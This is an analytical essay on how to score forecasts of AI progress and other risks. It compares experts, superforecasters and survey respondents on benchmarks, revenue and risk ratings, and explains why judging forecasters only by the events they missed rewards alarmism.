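The experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters', but their mean Brier scores differ by only 0.003. The superforecasters could have closed that gap with slightly better forecasts on the other 37 events. If none of those events happened, a forecast of 22.4% on each would give a Brier score of 0.05, and lowering each forecast to 21.6% would have been enough.

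The log score would show the miss more clearly. On the same assumptions, the superforecasters' mean log score would be 0.346, about 11% higher than the experts' 0.311, compared with 4% higher under the Brier score.

Several misses on the same subject are harder to hide in an average. If we also treat the three benchmark results as yes-or-no events and give both groups a Brier score of 0.05 on each of the remaining 34 questions, the mean scores become 0.131 for the superforecasters and 0.106 for the experts. The 0.025 gap is larger than the 0.017 gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems on ForecastBench in early 2026. So averaging over 38 questions can't by itself explain why the two groups nearly tied. The institute's method of scoring quantities may have penalised the benchmark errors less than this illustration does, or the superforecasters may have done better on other subjects.

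The superforecasters did better than the experts on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

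In all six cases, the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Since a score penalises errors in either direction, the experts' better accuracy on AI could offset their worse accuracy on hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone planning for AI should have expected faster progress than either group forecast, and someone investing in hydrogen should have expected slower progress, but an average score doesn't show the direction of the errors.

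The six outcomes are a small part of the record, and the institute highlighted them in its summary because they were surprising. The summary gives no individual results for the other 32 questions, some of which cover nuclear weapons, bioweapons and other indicators of AI progress.

### How much can four AI questions prove?

The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how strongly the four outcomes support the claim that the experts understood AI better, which might be a reason to trust their views about its dangers more. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the table, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

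The four outcomes were not independent. Better language models raised scores on all three benchmarks, and progress in mathematics helped with both MATH and the Olympiad. Someone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would probably have made forecasts that were too low on all four. If the outcomes all tested that one judgement, they would count as little more than a single question, and the ratio would be somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. The effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information, is between one and four. The individual ratios for the benchmarks are also approximate, because they use the probability each group gave to the actual score or higher, while an exact comparison would use the probability of that precise score.

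That is reasonable evidence that the experts had a better sense of how quickly benchmark scores would rise, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on how soon very capable systems arrive and how likely they are to cause a disaster. Benchmark results are evidence about the timing, but two people who agree on the timing can still disagree by a factor of ten about the danger.

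The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of various long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run forecasts are more credible.

This is a careful conclusion, and readers should not turn it into the stronger claim that forecasting skill has nothing to do with views on risk. Scores on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and luck weakens any correlation. Suppose that true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with some belief about long-run risk, but that skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The expected correlation in the data would be

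0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15.

With the tournament's 169 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of that size would be missed about half the time. The accuracy score also combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. It could therefore hide a link between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about AI risk, although a separate score based on so few AI questions would be even noisier.

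The lack of a link matters to people who already use the long-run forecasts. *The Returns to Science* treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but warns that the forecasts may be wrong because superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially. The two groups scored about equally on short-term questions, so their scores give the paper's readers no strong reason to side with either.

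More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1. The likelier outcome, that he doesn't, would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, so it would be weak evidence that they forecast better than the experts.

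### Early results from a larger panel

In 2025 the institute began a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, and the institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The "median expert" in the institute's reports therefore leaves out a lot of disagreement, and some panel members may turn out to be right when the median is badly wrong.

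As of October 2026, the institute appears not to have published an overall accuracy score for LEAP, and most of the questions in its published summaries concern dates at the end of 2026 or later. It has reported early results one at a time, mostly in posts about new surveys.

The clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing set of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Later models can only raise the record, so the final figure for 2026 will be at least 33%, a level the median expert had not expected until 2030. The institute concluded that the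 median expert was "substantially underestimating" AI progress, and cited the earlier misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY as further evidence.

A reader's comment below the post points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked the question, four models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. The median forecast of 14% meant about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that solves five out of 15 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Taking the best result from many models also favours lucky scores. The forecast was still far too low for the question asked, but this one result can't show precisely how much the experts underestimated the underlying progress.

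Another forecast looks accurate only if we ignore its date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the record would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. A table that listed only "3.4 hours" beside "3.1 hours" would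 make the experts' forecast look excellent, even though they had expected little more progress in about eight months than happened in the first three weeks.

Sometimes the wording of a question decides the result. In another 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) says this did not count because both models had already been released. That follows the written rules, but a table that listed only "not yet" would not show how close the suspension came to counting.

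LEAP also asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment complained that the institute's short post presented their answers very differently from its full report. The institute's analysis in July 2026 found that AI had probably matched superforecasters, and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time. Neither result necessarily answers LEAP's question, because matching superforecasters is not the same as beating them and the Metaculus tournament is a different contest.

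These cases support the institute's view that the experts have been too cautious about AI benchmarks, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how large the bias is. Forecasters don't always underestimate benchmark results. In a different survey, the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

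The forecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's impact since LEAP began. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups.

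On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. A reader who had learned from the 2022 tournament that superforecasters are more cautious about AI would wrongly expect the experts to give the earlier date.

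## What does a question-by-question account of AI forecasts show?

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers on AI, invited people to forecast AI progress over the next year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) that 421 people took part between 30 November and 20 January. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later compared the forecasts with the outcomes question by question.

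Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. For seven of the questions, respondents forecast a quantity at the end of 2025.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
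| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

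Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings. At the time, the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas.

| Rating in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: medium or higher | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons: high or higher | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
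| Persuasion: high or higher | 40% | Void | none |
| Model autonomy: medium or higher | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

### Errors in both directions

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It was 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a difference the average doesn't show. If overestimates are allowed to offset underestimates, the forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. This suggests that forecasters generally underestimated progress, but it still doesn't show the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified.

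The errors had different causes, so someone trying to improve the next set of forecasts would need to see them separately. On Cybench, many of the respondents who explained their reasoning thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The survey also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores would rise fast because companies were training their models specifically for that benchmark.

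Averaging the errors becomes harder once we include revenue and public concern. In percentage points, the forecast of public concern has the second-smallest error in the table, at 1.4 points, although it was more than three times the outcome. Revenue is in dollars, so it can't go into that average. We could use ratios instead. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 and the public concern forecast too high by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error (their geometric mean) is a factor of about 2.5. But that figure again doesn't show that one forecast was too low and the other too high.

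Epoch AI looked at why the revenue forecast fell so far short. One possibility was that people had forecast total revenue for 2025 rather than annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the full year, so confusion probably wasn't the main cause. Another possibility was that the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low, because it relied on a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the updated figure would have given $19.2 billion. The old starting figure explains perhaps a fifth of the error. Most of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in one year, which few respondents expected.

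### Were capabilities easier to forecast than effects?

Epoch AI concluded that the respondents were mostly right about benchmark scores but had mixed results on risks and real-world effects, and suggests that they had less good data on effects to extrapolate from. This is plausible, but the comparison depends on how we measure the errors. The median forecast implied that 38% of Cybench tasks would remain unsolved, but only 18% did. Measured this way, the forecast was off by a factor of 2.1, slightly worse than the factor of 1.9 for revenue.

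A fairer comparison uses the optional 80% intervals that some respondents added to their forecasts. Each is a range that the respondent thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these intervals should contain the outcome, whatever the units.

| Question | Share of 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
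| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

Revenue was clearly the biggest surprise, but respondents did slightly better on public concern than on Cybench. The evidence that effects are harder to forecast therefore comes largely from one question in one unusual year. The risk ratings don't add much because they depend on both what a model can do and what OpenAI decides to announce, so they are neither a direct measure of capability nor an effect on society.

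An earlier set of forecasts showed a similar split. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the AI Progress Tournament on Metaculus, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear outcomes by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined the direction of the errors separately from their size. For each question, he calculated how much of the forecast's probability lay below the actual result. If these figures clustered near 1, it would mean that results were repeatedly higher than expected.

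Prieto found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but this was because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They were also less accurate than Metaculus's forecasts of quantities in general, with an average log score of 0.70 compared with 2.17 for all such questions. On this version of the scale, higher is better and zero is the score for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

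Prieto doubted that some of the other measures were very informative about AI. One was the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations rather than AI. Forecasters also slightly overestimated the answers to his economic questions, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been due to chance. In 2025, forecasters greatly underestimated revenue. In both records, some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected, but the records don't support a general rule that forecasters overestimate AI's effects.

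Accuracy on benchmark questions also doesn't show who is right about when AI will match humans at everything. In the 2025 survey, people who expected this by 2030 did about as well on those questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult.

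### What the medians leave out

Readers can't tell from a median alone whether an outcome was surprising. Suppose one forecaster put revenue at $16 billion with an 80% interval of $8 billion to $35 billion, and another gave the same median with an 80% interval of $12 billion to $22 billion. The actual revenue of $30.4 billion was inside the first interval and well outside the second, but a table of medians would show the same error for both forecasters. The survey's intervals help, but only about a third of the people who answered the revenue question gave a usable one.

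The median can also look better than the individual forecasts behind it. It was within a point of the outcome on FrontierMath and 7 points off on SWE-bench Verified, yet more of the individual intervals contained the outcome on SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath median combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced in December, while the survey was open, that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous record was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. About a third of respondents had answered before the announcement, and the combined median happened to be 40%. If more people had answered early, the combined median would have been less accurate, even though the forecasters were just as skilled.

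The 30% forecast for CBRN weapons was the only risk rating on the wrong side of 50%. It was a weak miss, since a rival who had said 60% would gain a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1 from the outcome. A misses-only list with a threshold of 20% would leave out this forecast and every other rating in the survey. Yet it accounts for almost two-thirds of the total Brier penalty on the three ratings that resolved. Their mean Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time.

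Whether the CBRN question should have counted was uncertain. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its rating system with one that tracked biological and chemical risks differently and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to settle both the CBRN and persuasion questions as ambiguous. The organisers later settled the CBRN question as "yes" and voided only the persuasion question. If they had voided both, the mean Brier score would have been 0.141 instead of 0.258. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its rating unchanged, the mean over all four ratings would have been 0.233. With so few questions, these decisions affect the average more than most differences in skill would.

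The "yes" is also weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because the question was about the rating OpenAI would report, and companies can adopt a high rating as a precaution. A reader of a later post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to treating such ratings as proof that models could help build biological weapons. OpenAI had written that it expected upcoming models to reach the high level, and Anthropic only that it could not rule out needing its stricter safeguards.

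Even a published outcome can change. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. An update in July also altered most of OSWorld's tasks. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 came from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. The forecast of 1.1 may therefore have been less accurate than it looks.

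### When the error is in the yardstick

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from real software projects. For each problem, a model receives the code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes hidden automatic tests. The median respondent expected a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%, or about 36 fewer problems solved, which looks like a clear case of people expecting too much from AI.

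Epoch AI thought it unlikely that faulty problems had held the scores down. It assumed that 5% to 10% of the problems (25 to 50) were flawed, which would still allow a score of at least 90%. A separate Epoch AI study had found the error rate relatively low. Together, the models Epoch AI tested had also solved 87% of the problems at least once.

About a month later, OpenAI published a much higher estimate in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for fixes to issues that the description had left out.

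Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass none of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a forecast of 88% could not have come true. A model scoring 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound problems, so the respondents would have underestimated its ability.

But models could pass some of the faulty problems. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, apparently because the model's training data included information about the fixes. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the model recalled from a project's release notes. If a model scoring 80.9% had passed 31 faulty problems, it would have solved about 89% of the sound ones. It may have memorized answers to some of those too, which would make its score overstate its skill. Scores have since risen far above 83.6%. One of the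 benchmark's creators wrote on Hacker News that an Anthropic model had reached 93.9%.

The tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed fixes written by AI systems and would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests. The programs that let a model read files and run code also affect scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page recorded an upgrade to these programs and to the limits on how much text a model could use, after which scores improved significantly.

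The respondents were still wrong, because the question asked for the best published score. Someone who foresaw the faulty tests deserves credit for a lower forecast. But the 7-point error doesn't show that the respondents overestimated how well AI would write software. The faulty tests alone could account for the error, while the leaked answers raised scores, and nobody has measured the two effects precisely enough to say which was larger. A per-event report at least lets readers exclude this question or mark it as doubtful once they learn of the problem.

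### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* includes these comparisons.

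| Quantity | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They then combined 15 predictions into a single figure and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They first gave each prediction a multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, but it rose only 2.5. By simple proportion, that is about a fifth of the predicted pace. They averaged the multipliers within categories such as computing power, then across categories, and got between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average.

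They used this figure to adjust the scenario's dates. The final acceleration was due to begin in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start to late 2027. The end would move from December 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power to slow, so their own adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

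The result depends heavily on how the authors weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction had counted equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because they were less interested in computing power than in what AI systems could do with it. This is reasonable, but a reader who weighted the predictions equally could get a figure almost 20 points higher from the same results.

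For one forecast, the ratio of actual to predicted pace depends on which version of the prediction we use. METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability advanced at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model that matched the scenario. But the graph they originally published contained an error and showed a faster rise, and actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted.

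Another multiplier, the 17% for "uplift", was low mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting point, as one of them explained in a comment on Second Thoughts. Uplift is how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The authors had overestimated it in early 2025 because a METR trial of AI coding tools had not yet come out. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.3 to 1.5 over a year, then decided that uplift had really started at 1.1 and had since reached 1.3. Uplift would have grown by the full 0.2 but made no progress beyond the original starting point. Below the original post, one of the authors also accepted that the scenario was "arguably" graded too harshly on this point.

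*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a pace of 70% to 90%, higher than in February, but it grades a different set of predictions. It leaves out the predictions about computing power in late 2025 and the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had fallen far behind. It also splits uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems. Without a pace for the same predictions on both dates, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from faster progress.

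These differences matter because the authors use the figure to estimate dates. They calculate that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo brought his own forecast forward by one month because of the 75% figure.

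The percentage also doesn't measure forecasting skill as a Brier score does, because the scenario gave no probabilities. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are useful even when any particular one is unlikely. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. If we stretch the calendar evenly to fit that date, it implies a pace of only 35% to 40% of the scenario's, so 65% would have been faster than he expected. But he may have expected the delays to come later, in which case progress in 2025 would be a poor test of his view.

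Some of the scenario's predictions can't be graded as a pace of progress. It predicted that the leading US company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors judged the real lead to be zero to two months. It also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the authors thought they would probably have heard about if it had happened. They called public concern about AI their biggest predictive error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. They graded such predictions in words, mostly with verdicts such as "fairly accurate", and judged overall that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that claims about whether an AI system has safe goals can't be graded like benchmark scores, since nobody can check them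 until something goes wrong.

Even a simple count of hits requires these choices. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. For the ten forecasts it made in 2025, counting partial hits as half raises the rate from 20% to 45%, because five of them were partial hits. The report's forecasts had no probabilities either, so we can't tell how bold they were or whether 48% is a good success rate. But the report publishes a reason for every grade, so readers can dispute individual ones.

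### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's 2026 survey closed on 25 January. Its questions concern the end of the year, and as of October 2026 the organisers appear not to have published any results. AI Futures Project's announcement of the survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, reports that Lifland kept his name off the 2025 leaderboard because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Three of his colleagues forecast under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

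Some individual forecasts for 2026 already look too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, he thought his forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete was clearly too low. He had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. He later decided that this had been disproved too, but when he checked the details, he found the case more ambiguous than he had assumed.

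## Is it fair to judge forecasters by the events they missed?

People usually start arguing about a forecast after something unexpected happens. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official. By contrast, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines of both kinds, and they argue that judging forecasters only after a disaster will discredit even the best of them and reward people who always predict disaster. They call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

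### How the wrong forecaster wins

Suppose forecasters are asked about 100 possible disasters, ten of which happen, and nobody could have known which ten. An honest forecaster gives each disaster a probability of 10%, while an alarmist gives each one 90%.

| | Honest forecaster (10%) | Alarmist (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score, all 100 questions | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Mean Brier score, the ten events that happened | 0.81 | 0.01 |
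| Misses (events given less than 20%) | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms (non-events given more than 80%) | 0 | 90 |

The alarmist looks almost perfect on the ten events that happened, each of which favours her over the honest forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. But each of the 90 events that didn't happen favours the honest forecaster by the same ratio, and a list of only the missed events leaves out all 90.

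Even with more skill, the honest forecaster would score worse than the alarmist on the events that happened. Suppose she gave a probability of 40% on 20 questions, eight of which resolved yes, and 2.5% on the other 80, two of which resolved yes. Her mean Brier score over all 100 questions would improve from 0.09 to 0.068. On the ten events that happened, it would be 0.48, still far worse than the alarmist's 0.01.

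Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome was the sum of a part a good forecaster could know in advance, which accounted for a third of the variance, and a part nobody could know. The "perfect" forecast was the knowable part, and the "extremist" forecast was that part plus 2.5, a deliberate, very large exaggeration.

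| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times as large as the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but smaller on the highest 5%. Those outcomes average about 2.06. On average, only a third of that, or 0.69, came from the knowable part, and the rest was luck that nobody could have predicted. The perfect forecasts were therefore about 1.37 too low here on average, while the extremist's were about 1.13 too high.

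The same problem arises when forecasters give a full probability distribution instead of a single number. When Lerch and colleagues repeated the comparison with distributions, the extremist again came last when scored on all outcomes and first when scored on only the highest 5%, under both the CRPS and the log score.

The size of the problem depends on how predictable the subject is. In the simulation, the perfect forecast has a lower squared error than an exaggeration of 2.5, even on extreme outcomes, once a forecaster can predict about 40% of the variance. A smaller exaggeration would still score better than the perfect forecast on the highest outcomes unless the forecaster could predict them exactly. A list of missed earthquakes or recessions is a poor test of a seismologist or an economist because so much of what happens is unpredictable, whereas a list of missed eclipses would be a fair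 test of an astronomer.

There is some evidence that this affects real forecasters. Lerch and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which Denrell and Fang examined the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The economists who did better at forecasting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

### Selecting by outcome and grouping by forecast

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q and reports p has an expected penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when she reports what she believes. Scoring only the events that happened removes the second term, so her best report is 100% whatever she believes.

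Milder versions of the same selection also reward exaggeration. Suppose every question counts, but events that happened count w times as much as those that didn't. The expected penalty becomes wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and the best report is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If events count ten times as much as non-events, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 53%. Gneiting and Ranjan proved the general result in 2011, and Lerch and colleagues also give it: multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The forecaster then does best by multiplying their honest distribution by the weights and rescaling it so the probabilities add up to 1.

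Grouping questions by forecast doesn't create this incentive. One group might contain every question to which a forecaster gave 10%, whether or not the event happened. If she is calibrated, about 10% of those events should have happened. She made the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so luck can't affect which questions are in the group. The alarmist's 90% group would contain all 100 questions but only ten events that happened, which shows that her forecasts were much too high.

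A list of misses includes a question only if the forecaster gave the event a low probability and it happened. The list would be a fair test of calibration if it also included the low forecasts for events that didn't happen. The forecaster would publish every forecast below 20% with its outcome, and readers could compare how many of the events happened with how many she expected.

Grouping by forecast is less safe when two forecasters compete and their forecasts decide which questions count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems, A and B, on hours of heavy rain. B's developers see A's forecast first. If the agency counts every hour for which either system forecast at least 20 mm, B's developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to be closer to the truth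 than A's forecast, so they add only hours they expect to win. If the agency counts only hours for which A forecast at least 20 mm, A's developers can avoid the comparison by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm.

### Weighting extremes without rewarding alarm

People who care mainly about extremes can still give them extra weight, if they attach the weight to thresholds chosen in advance and not to outcomes. The usual tool is the threshold-weighted CRPS:

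twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z. 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise, so the squared difference is the Brier score for a forecast of whether the quantity would be at most z. The weight w(z) sets how much the threshold z matters. If w(z) is 1 everywhere, the formula gives the ordinary CRPS. To concentrate on high values, an analyst can set w(z) to 1 above some level and 0 below it. The score stays proper because it adds up proper scores using weights fixed before the outcome is known.

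*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with an example. The record temperature at some place is 40°C, and the forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 41°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. The score counts only thresholds above 40°C. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the score is about 1.45. If it reaches only 38°C, the score is about 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% chance of a new record and there wasn't one. A score restricted to record-breaking days would leave out the second case, so it would not penalize the false alarm.

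In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a weighted score for outcomes above 1.64 (the top 5%) restores the correct ranking of the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the perfect forecast scores 0.018, the forecast that ignores the knowable part 0.019, and the extremist forecast 0.575.

They also tested the method on US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared four statistical models. Two used only past values of the variable being forecast, and two also used other economic data. In each pair, one model assumed constant volatility and the other let its volatility and coefficients change over time. They counted a quarter as extreme if inflation exceeded 0.98%, as it did in about a tenth of the 106 quarters. The table gives CRPS values for forecasts of the current quarter's inflation.

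| Model | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only | Weighted score, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, constant | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| One variable, changing | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Four variables, constant | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Four variables, changing | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The four-variable model with constant volatility ranks last over all quarters, first in the high-inflation quarters, and last again on the weighted score. The high-inflation ranking is based on only about 11 quarters, so some of the reversal could be chance. But selecting those quarters also made all four models appear to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

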